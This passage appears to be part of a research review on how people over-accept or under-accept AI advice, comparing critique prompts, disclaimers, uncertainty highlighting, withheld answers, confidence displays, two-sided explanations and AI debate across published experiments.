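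Deciding first does not seem to help users notice that a system has become less reliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* compared 24 people who judged each case before seeing the AI's recommendation with 24 who saw the recommendation first. The AI became less reliable during the experiment. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, eight people who judged first said they had noticed the decline, compared with ten in the other group. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear added benefit from forced reflection during a live chat.

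### Asking what the AI has assumed

Unlike a pause, a critique prompt gives users something to look for. Ghosh and colleagues tested two prompts on 214 people who reviewed AI-assisted writing. Everyone saw the same five pieces of work, including an analysis of product reviews and a tidied-up set of council minutes. For each piece, GPT-4o had written a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, responded to a prompt if they were given one, rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers used to judge whether they had caught the error.

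One group had to choose at least one step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in that step. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both prompts, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions prompt is a forcing function because users must respond before they can go on. It is also a critique prompt because it directs them to the premises of the AI's reasoning. If it reduced overacceptance, we would not know whether the interruption or the question was responsible. Comparing it with the "what if" prompt helps separate the two, since that prompt also interrupts users but does not ask them to identify a premise.

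Overacceptance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the "what if" prompt, a significant difference (p = .008). Neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this test shows only that it did better than "what if". People accepted somewhat more wrong drafts with the "what if" prompt than with no prompt, so part of the gap may be due to "what if" distracting them. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest error-free drafts, though no difference in underacceptance was significant.

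Still, the gap between the prompts suggests that the question matters as well as the pause. For example, one of 12 other people interviewed had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. The assumptions prompt led them back to one step of the plan, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume access to information that was not in the source material.

The prompts also differed in how much help they gave. GPT-4o had written a likely assumption and a distractor for each step, and participants could choose one or write their own. The "what if" questions came from a fixed template. A clear statement of what a step assumes may itself point the reader to the problem. To that extent, the prompt gave people new information, as a counterargument would, as well as making them think.

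The group without a prompt was also a demanding comparison. Everyone had to write feedback on any problems they found, and good feedback could earn a bonus, so even this group had a kind of critique prompt. In ordinary use nobody asks for such feedback, so an assumptions prompt might make more difference there.

### A conflict within the results

Ghosh and colleagues also estimated how often each group judged the work accurately, using a mixed-effects model, which accounts for differences between participants and tasks. These estimates rank the groups in the opposite order to the raw results, so this second analysis appears to contradict the first.

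| Prompt | Rank in raw accuracy | Accuracy estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% |
| Both prompts | 2nd | 42% |
| None | 3rd | 52% |
| "What if" | 4th | 58% |

Taken at face value, the model implies that the assumptions prompt did harm. With the prompt, the odds of an accurate judgement were less than half the odds without one (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two sets of results as consistent.

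Adjusting for personality and task can shift an estimate, but it is unlikely to reverse the whole order. A simpler explanation is that inaccurate judgements were coded as successes in the model. The task results are reversed too, since people were less accurate on the flawed drafts in the raw data but more accurate on them in the model. In the appendix, Ghosh and colleagues also interpret the low figure for the assumptions prompt as a lower chance of judging the work *incorrectly*, which makes sense only if the coding was reversed. In that case, adjusted accuracy would be much higher with the assumptions prompt (67%) than with no prompt (48%).

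However, the paper's formal definition codes an accurate judgement as 1, and reversed coding would not explain the p-values. In comparisons that correct for multiple tests, the 19-point gap between the assumptions prompt alone and no prompt has a p-value of .33, while the 9-point gap between the assumptions prompt alone and both prompts together has a p-value of .06. The two comparison groups had 60 and 59 people, so the larger gap should not have the higher p-value. Until someone rechecks the data, the experiment cannot show whether the assumptions prompt is better or worse than no prompt.

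Other signs of careful thought are a poor guide to whether a prompt reduces overacceptance. Participants changed their readiness rating most often after the assumptions prompt, but the difference from no prompt was no longer significant after adjustment, and a changed rating is not necessarily a better one. Participants also rated the two prompts together as significantly more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overacceptance.

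An AI can also write the critique. Drosos and colleagues (2025) studied such critiques with 24 people. Their evidence is qualitative, so it can suggest how people respond to a critique and what annoys them about it, but it can't establish how many wrong answers a critique stops people from accepting or how many right ones it makes them reject. An earlier experiment by Danry and colleagues, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), offers more direct support. As Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarise it, people were better at telling good claims from bad ones when the AI framed its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation or no feedback. The questions therefore did more than make people suspicious of claims in general.

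### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggest that people accept wrong AI answers because checking them doesn't seem worth the trouble, which would account for overacceptance without deference or persuasion. In their five studies with 731 people, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, explanations reduced overacceptance only when checking was easier than solving the problem.

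A simple inequality expresses the idea. Checking is worthwhile when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *s* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of the effort. Suppose an assistant is wrong one time in four, a check catches half of its errors, and each error costs the user 40 cents. A check is then worth 5 cents of effort. If the assistant is wrong only one time in twenty, a check is worth 1 cent. A sensible user of a better assistant will therefore check less often and accept a larger share of the errors that remain.

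On this view, the choice of remedy should depend more on the task than on why the user is inclined to accept. In the meal experiment, people could check the ingredient by looking at the picture again, so a short pause could be enough. Those who had to answer first had already done most of the checking, and comparing their answer with the AI's took almost no effort. In Ghosh and colleagues' product review task, the source material was 971 words long and the draft 521, so a full check took a lot of effort. The assumptions prompt directed people to a particular step and its premise, while the "what if" prompt had them imagine consequences, which didn't reduce how much they had to check.

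Paying people may have helped so little on the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used because thinking harder can't tell a person the colour of a uniform they don't remember. Payment raises *L*, but *s* stays close to zero. People who enjoy effortful thinking have a lower *c*, which would explain why some forcing functions seem to work better for them.

The other two explanations are still needed alongside this account, because something has to determine a user's estimate of *q*. People who defer to a capable system may underestimate *q*, and so may people who have just read a convincing argument. Effort also can't explain why people in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues gave up correct answers they had felt almost sure of, since keeping those answers would have taken no effort.

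When users have no firm answer of their own, as is common when they ask an AI for help, the effort of checking probably matters more. Designers can reduce that effort by showing users which part of an answer most needs a check. They can also make accepting an answer more work by withholding the final answer, so users have to complete the reasoning themselves.

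## Disclaimers, uncertainty highlighting and withheld answers on reasoning questions

Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer should make it easier to check, and withholding the answer should make it harder to accept without thinking. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested both remedies and a plain disclaimer on questions that people could reason about but not look up. They recorded responses to good and bad advice separately, so their results can show whether a remedy helped people tell good advice from bad or only made them accept less advice overall.

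### Four versions of the advice

The researchers recruited 400 American adults online and analysed the answers of 397. Each person answered two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated from photographs how many beans were in two glass jars. One jar held 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans.

People answered each question alone, read advice that GPT-4o had written in advance, and then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was right half the time. For the jars, the suggested number was very low, low, good, high or very high. Correct answers earned a small bonus both before and after the advice, and a jar estimate counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true number.

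The comparison group saw a recommended answer with an explanation. The disclaimer group saw the same text, followed by a one-sentence request to "verify this information" because the chatbot might not know their full situation. The request was the same for right and wrong advice, and it was about the limits of the chatbot's knowledge, not any attempt to persuade.

The highlighting group saw some words of the advice in pink or red. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. The researchers marked words in pink if the model had given them a probability between about 37% and 61%, and in red if the probability was lower. A note explained that pink meant slightly uncertain and red meant uncertain, but not how the researchers had chosen the words.

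For the remaining group, the advice left out the answer. On the logic questions, it gave reasons for one option without naming that option. On the jars, it set out a calculation without the final step, so people had to work out the number themselves.

All participants had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which is itself a forcing function. The experiment therefore measured what each remedy added to that step. The effects could differ for users who ask an AI before answering on their own.

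### Measuring responses to good and bad advice

Bo and colleagues analysed only the roughly seven in eight cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. Each had one of four outcomes.

| | Followed the advice | Did not follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice would have improved the answer** | Positive LLM reliance (PL) | Negative self-reliance (NS) |
| **The advice would not have improved the answer** | Negative LLM reliance (NL) | Positive self-reliance (PS) |

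The paper's two main measures are shares of these outcomes:

- Relative LLM reliance, RLR = PL / (PL + NS), is the share of helpful advice that people accepted.
- Relative self-reliance, RSR = PS / (PS + NL), is the share of unhelpful advice that people resisted.

Overacceptance is therefore 1 − RSR and underacceptance is 1 − RLR. Discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, is RLR + RSR − 1. The researchers instead used the ratio RLR / (1 − RSR), which equals 1 when people accept helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. This ratio can rise just because people accept less advice. The hypothetical stern warning described earlier, which lowered both acceptance rates by 20 points, would raise it from 1.13 to 1.17 without changing discernment.

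A study that reports only average accuracy can miss a serious harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians an AI system that cites its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, but that gain is the net result of 110 wrong answers that became right and 23 right answers that became wrong. Chanda and colleagues define self-reliance as the share of physicians with a right first answer who kept it when the AI was wrong. Bo and colleagues also include people who began with a different wrong answer, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

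### Results on the logic questions

| Version of the advice | RLR | RSR | Ratio | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62* | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62* | 1.35 | 14 points |
| With the answer withheld | 0.58 | 0.63* | 1.54 | 21 points |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the comparison group. The discernment column is calculated from the rounded rates and was not tested in the paper.

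Overacceptance was 56% in the comparison group and between 37% and 44% with the remedies. Highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14 points, so most of its improvement came from people accepting less advice of any kind. Withholding the answer lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 19 points and of right advice by 8 points. Only the disclaimer group accepted more right advice than the comparison group, and only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly (p = .04).

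The evidence that the disclaimer improved discernment is weak. Neither of its two rates differed significantly from the comparison group's. The researchers also tested the ratio 12 times across the two tasks, so one result at p = .04 could easily be due to chance. They designed the experiment to detect a change of about 0.4 in the ratio, and withholding the answer raised it by 0.37 (p = .09). The results therefore don't show that a disclaimer works better than withholding the answer.

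None of the remedies significantly changed how many final answers were correct. Across all groups, people got 36% of the logic questions right on their own and 46% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer every time either they or the AI had it.

### Results on the jars

An estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, so Bo and colleagues measured acceptance by the weight of advice:

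(final estimate − first estimate) / (advised number − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 300, reads advice of 500 and settles on 400 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. The researchers repeated the analysis with three definitions of acceptance: moving at all towards the advice (a weight above 0.01), moving more than halfway (above 0.5) and moving nearly all the way (above 0.99). Each cell below gives RLR followed by RSR.

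| Version of the advice | Any movement | More than half | Nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 0.91 / 0.15 | 0.80 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.68 |
| With a disclaimer | 0.91 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.47 | 0.39 / 0.79* |
| With highlighting | 0.93 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.42 | 0.30* / 0.77 |
| With the answer withheld | 0.67* / 0.43* | 0.45 / 0.55* | 0.34 / 0.67 |

No remedy significantly improved the ratio under any definition. When the answer was withheld, people were much less likely to move more than halfway towards the advice, whether or not it was helpful. They showed no discernment, accepting 45% of the helpful advice and 45% of the unhelpful advice. The paper reports p = .17 for the fall in RLR from 0.80 to 0.45, which is probably a misprint, because the smaller fall from 0.91 to 0.67 has p < .001.

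The disclaimer may have helped only on the LSAT logic questions because people can check an argument against the question's text, whereas many of the beans in a photograph are hidden behind others. The disclaimer gave no hint about which answers were wrong, but its request to verify may have sent people back to the argument, as a critique prompt would. However, people in the disclaimer group spent little more time on the advice than the comparison group did, which gives no sign that they checked it more carefully.

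### Confidence and time

People rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 before and after the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one (p = .02). When the groups were analyzed separately, this pattern was significant only with highlighting. The disclaimer did better here too. Among people who switched to the AI's answer, only those shown the disclaimer gained significantly less confidence when that answer was wrong than when it was right.

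If confidence rises after mistakes, users have less reason to check them. Longer explanations may add to the problem. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment with 301 people in which Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Withholding the answer slowed people down the most. Bo and colleagues measured the time people spent on the advice relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, and for the jars this ratio nearly doubled when people had to finish the calculation themselves. Highlighting also slowed people down, and it was the only remedy that made them rate the advice as less accurate. All three remedies made people rate the advice as less helpful.

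### What indiscriminate rejection costs

Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and users accept every answer. If a remedy makes them reject 20% of the answers at random, they will on average reject 2 wrong answers and 18 right ones. In a study that recorded only how users responded to wrong answers, overacceptance would appear to have fallen by a fifth.

If users then answer those 20 questions themselves and get half of them right, their total falls from 90 to 72 + 10 = 82. To stay at 90, they would need to get 18 right, matching the assistant's accuracy.

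The acceptance rates on the logic questions allow a similar estimate for real remedies. If people disagreed with the assistant 100 times, the assistant was right in 90 of them, and the rates stayed the same, highlighting would prevent about 2 errors but lose about 13 right answers. Withholding the answer would also prevent about 2 errors but lose about 7 right answers. The disclaimer would prevent about 1 error, and users would accept 4 or 5 more right answers, if its apparent benefit is real.

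### Why a mark on each answer can do more than an overall figure

Telling users that the assistant is right 90% of the time does not help them find the 10 wrong answers in 100, because the figure applies equally to all of them. The track records that Jones and colleagues let people learn from feedback have the same limit. An overall figure can still help users who know some questions better than others, because they can use their own knowledge to separate the cases. A user who is justifiably 95% sure of an answer should keep it, and one who is 60% sure should accept the assistant's.

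A confidence mark that varies by answer can provide this separation. Suppose the assistant marks 80 of its answers as 99% likely to be right and the other 20 as 55% likely, and that 79 of the first group and 11 of the second are right. Rejecting the 20 doubtful answers avoids 9 of the 10 errors but discards 11 right answers. If the user can get 13 of those 20 questions right alone, they end up with 79 + 13 = 92 correct answers, compared with 90 from accepting everything and about 85 from rejecting 20 answers at random. The user could also spend all their checking time on the 20 doubtful answers.

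These marks are well calibrated, meaning that answers marked 55% are right about 55% of the time. The marks also have to differ between right and wrong answers, since an assistant that is right 90% of the time could mark every answer 90% and still be calibrated. Marks that are higher for wrong answers can still be useful if users learn to read them. In one condition of the experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), the AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence, so people could do well by trusting it more when its confidence was low.

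Language models often mark their uncertainty poorly. Earlier work summarised in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models were less accurate when they expressed certainty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) links a model's stated confidence more closely to its commitment to an answer than to whether the answer is right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers present confident wording as a calibrated probability only if they have validated it for the specific task.

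Highlighting individual words can also mislead readers. A model may give a correct word a low probability because several synonyms would fit, and it may give a high probability to every word of a false statement.

### Trials of confidence displays

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares perfectly placed hedges with a model's own. When the researchers hedged exactly the answers that were wrong, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right answers went from 79% to 74%, which was not a significant change. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, therefore doubled from 20 points to 40.

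The researchers then placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, and 69% of those hedges fell on wrong answers. Acceptance of hedged wrong answers fell from 57% to 41%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Acceptance of hedged right answers fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of unhedged wrong answers rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, and people may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that the answer was safe to accept.

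Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of displaying uncertainty with 192 people on eight hard medical questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, half of which were wrong. One display gave a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another scored each argument for or against it, and the third highlighted uncertain words. People could follow links and search the web before deciding.

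| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy or made people significantly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting words significantly raised overall agreement with the AI, whereas in the experiment by Bo and colleagues it had made people more resistant. Scores for each argument led people to check less. They clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without a display. Villavicencio and colleagues did not correct the model's scores, even when it was highly confident in wrong answers, so the trial mainly shows what users can expect from displays based on an ordinary model's scores.

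Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six questions out of ten. Some students saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw the probability it gave to each option. Students who saw probabilities corrected 35% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't, but accepted only 55% of its right answers, compared with 62.5%. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 47% with probabilities and 48.5% without. These differences may be noise, since each group had only 20 students. The model also often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, which limited how much showing them could help.

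Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanation instead did much better on both counts, accepting 89% of its right answers and correcting 47.5% of its wrong ones. On these questions, students could check the reasons in an explanation but had to take a number on trust.

Users may also fail to make full use of a good uncertainty signal. In another study by Cohen and colleagues, students solved visual puzzles with a different model, whose probabilities were more spread out. Students who saw these probabilities got 60.5% right. A simple rule, accepting the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise keeping the student's, would have got 69.5% right. The researchers calculated this figure afterwards from the same students' answers, so it may overstate how well the rule would work with new users.

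### Putting uncertainty into words

Villavicencio and colleagues report that in an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, and a more impersonal phrase about uncertainty was less effective. Readers may take the first-person phrase to be about the particular answer, while the impersonal one is easier to read as a routine disclaimer.

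The largest recent trial found only small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label or percentage, and others saw confident or doubtful wording with icons for the sources. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The effect was about the same for right and wrong answers, so these displays improve judgement only if low confidence is shown mostly on wrong answers. The experiment measured impressions and did not ask people to make a decision.

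In interviews, Warren and colleagues found that people disagreed about what confidence meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". The researchers suggest explaining the scores more clearly, but this may not be enough. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the system.

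*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a survey of 115 people about 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot. Respondents generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they said they would seek a second opinion. The survey did not vary tone, disclaimers and accuracy independently, so it can't isolate the effect of each.

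### When an informative sign is wrong

Citations can also indicate how reliable each answer is. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether the sources supported the AI's answer. The AI was right 93% of the time when most physicians saw support in at least one source and 66% of the time when they did not. Physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's right answer in 77% of cases when they saw support and 34% when they saw none.

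Physicians also accepted the AI's wrong answers more often when they saw support for them in the sources. Those who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they saw some. The sources may have persuaded them, or physicians who already found the wrong answer plausible may have been quicker to see support for it. The study cannot separate these explanations because it did not assign supportive citations at random.

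## Showing the case for and against a claim

Supporting sources can make a wrong answer more convincing, so some researchers have tried showing people the opposing case as well. Si, Goyal and colleagues ran an early test in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers.

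The researchers divided the crowdworkers into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third group read a short explanation in which ChatGPT used those paragraphs to argue that the claim was true or false. The "both sides" group read two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it, and did not learn which side ChatGPT would have taken. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

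ChatGPT's one-sided verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when that verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
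| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

Because there were only two possible answers, people who were correct 35% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong accepted its wrong verdict the other 65% of the time. The discernment figures come from the rounded rates.

Showing both sides cut agreement with wrong verdicts from 65% to 44%, but also cut agreement with right verdicts from 87% to 73%. Both changes were significant. Two-sided explanations did not significantly beat the Wikipedia paragraphs on either kind of claim. The main advantage of the one-sided explanation was speed, since people took about one minute per claim with it and two and a half with the paragraphs.

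Showing both sides improves overall accuracy only if the assistant is wrong often enough. It raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when the assistant's verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the verdict was right. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, the gain outweighs the loss only when 21(1 − *p*) > 14*p*, or *p* < 0.6. ChatGPT was right much more often than that. People who read its one-sided explanations were correct 74% of the time, and the rates in the table imply about 69% for people who read both sides. The break-even point is a rough estimate because each group had only 16 people.

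### Choosing the side that sounds better

Participants also explained how they decided. In 41.8% of the answers about two-sided explanations, they compared how convincing the two sides were. One wrote, "The refutation seems more logically sound." In another 26.9%, both explanations supported the same answer because ChatGPT could not or did not argue for the other one.

Showing both sides works when the argument for the wrong side is visibly bad. For example, ChatGPT was arguing against the true claim that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. It wrote that more than one spacecraft must have visited because there were proposals for future missions, and that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim of more than 13. A reader can reject both arguments without knowing any astronomy.

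The method fails when a false fact is enough to support the wrong side. Another claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT argued for the claim by repeating that he ranked third and against it by saying he ranked fifth, and it credited Wikipedia both times. Someone who has only the two explanations can't tell which is right.

In a simple model, the effect of showing both sides depends on how often the true side sounds better. Suppose this happens with probability *t*, and readers always choose the side that sounds better. They then accept right answers with probability *t* and wrong answers with probability 1 − *t*, so their discernment, the difference between the two, is 2*t* − 1. Their accuracy is *t*, however accurate the assistant is. If the assistant is right more often than *t*, they would do better to accept all its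 answers.

In the ChatGPT experiment, people who read both the case for and the case against a claim judged it correctly 73% of the time when ChatGPT's own verdict was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong. The case for the truth was therefore weakest on the claims where readers most needed it, probably in part because the same model wrote both explanations. If ChatGPT misread the evidence when it gave its verdict, it probably also made a weak case for the correct answer. These claims may also have been harder, since people given the Wikipedia paragraphs did no better on them.

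The fall in overacceptance from 65% to 44% is what we would expect if text persuades people and a counterargument makes it less persuasive. But the two-sided explanations also left out ChatGPT's verdict, so readers had no AI answer to defer to. People who saw only the claim and the paragraphs had no verdict either, and their answers matched 46% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. The experiment therefore can't show whether the counterargument or the missing verdict caused the fall.

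### Both arguments, with the AI's answer still available

A later experiment comes closer to separating these effects. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People answered alone, then again after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Before the conversation, half read the model's arguments for both answers. Everyone could press a button to ask the model the original question, so people who read the arguments could still get its answer.

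The researchers had recorded the model's guess for each question beforehand. Each participant got four questions, and the model's guess was right on three of them. The researchers told participants that the model was right most of the time. After the conversation, people who had not read the two arguments had typically multiplied the odds they gave to the model's guess by about five, compared with about three for those who had read them.

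When the model's guess was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < .001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. They found no matching loss when the guess was right. However, their planned tests showed no effect of the arguments on how differently people responded to right and wrong guesses (p = .48) or on overall accuracy. The arguments also made people's stated probabilities somewhat less accurate overall, because the model was usually right and people trusted it less after reading them.

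These results support the persuasion explanation better than the earlier experiment does, because both groups could ask for the model's answer. But deference may still have played a part, because someone who watches a model argue confidently for two opposite answers also learns that its confidence means little, and could trust it less as a source.

People who used the model got 71% of the questions right after the conversation, compared with 75% for the model's guesses (p = .007). Those who had read both arguments got 73% right, which was not significantly different from the model.

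An earlier study by Bowman and colleagues (2022) had more encouraging results. People working with a model did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy doesn't require anyone to spot a bad argument, and it becomes less useful as models come to know nearly everything their users know.

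Some people found errors by questioning the model. The researchers read all 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's guess had been wrong. In 40 of them, the person drew out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model simply supported the right answer this time.

The second study tested whether people check better when an AI tells them what to check. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up, such as the exact meaning of the verb in a Lojban translation.

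The lists did not help. People who had them got 73% of the questions right, and people without them got 74%. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without AI help also got 73%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, which may explain the result. People also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people took support for any statement in the answer as support for its conclusion.

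### Contradictions and sources

Readers who can't judge between two good arguments may still notice when one argument contradicts itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links to sources with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

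| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
| An explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 3 points |

Discernment was negative for bare answers because the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a good remedy should. But people seldom opened them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who could have clicked but did not. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may reflect differences between those who clicked and those who didn't.

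Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent (p = .002). With no explanation, they agreed about 73% of the time. A visible contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the persuasive effect of adding an explanation.

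This evidence is limited because Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions themselves, and the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Even so, contradictions have an advantage over counterarguments as a warning sign. None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained one, so a reader who rejected every self-contradictory explanation would have lost no right answers. An added counterargument appears beside both right and wrong answers. When the crowdworkers who used ChatGPT's one-sided explanations reached the truth despite a wrong explanation, they also mentioned most often that it contradicted itself (40.7%).

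Readers still accepted most of the self-contradictory answers, which suggests that many had not followed the reasoning. Kim and colleagues recommend trying interfaces that point out the contradictions. This will help less if newer models give wrong answers that don't contradict themselves.

### Debates between two AIs

In a debate, each AI can answer the other's points, so a false statement may be challenged, unlike the one in the explanation about Joe Torre. AI safety researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Its supporters hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. Trials usually compare debate with a single AI adviser told to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

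Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources and answer their questions. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and went from 61% to 60% with a single adviser.

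In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% (p = .028). Two other groups read debates in the same format before discussing them. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Among the 80 people with a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

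The next table separates people whose first answer was wrong from those whose first answer was right. The rates are calculated from the published percentages. For the COVID-19 trial, they cover only people with mainstream views, because the paper doesn't give enough detail about the others.

| Trial | Format | Corrected a wrong first answer | Abandoned a right first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 42% | 36% |
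| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 41% | 44% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 16% |

In both trials, debate mainly stopped people from giving up right answers. It corrected wrong answers about as often as a single adviser did, even though every debate included the case for the truth and the single adviser made that case only half the time. Among people with sceptical views on COVID-19, debate's advantage over the single adviser was smaller (69% correct against 64%) and not statistically significant.

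An opponent seems to weaken good arguments as well as bad ones. When a single adviser disagreed with people who held mainstream views, it convinced them 78% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. In debates, the side that disagreed with them convinced them 43% of the time when it was right and 13% when it was wrong. People accepted both right and wrong claims less often, but the gap grew from 17 points to 30, a larger gain in discernment than most reliability displays have produced.

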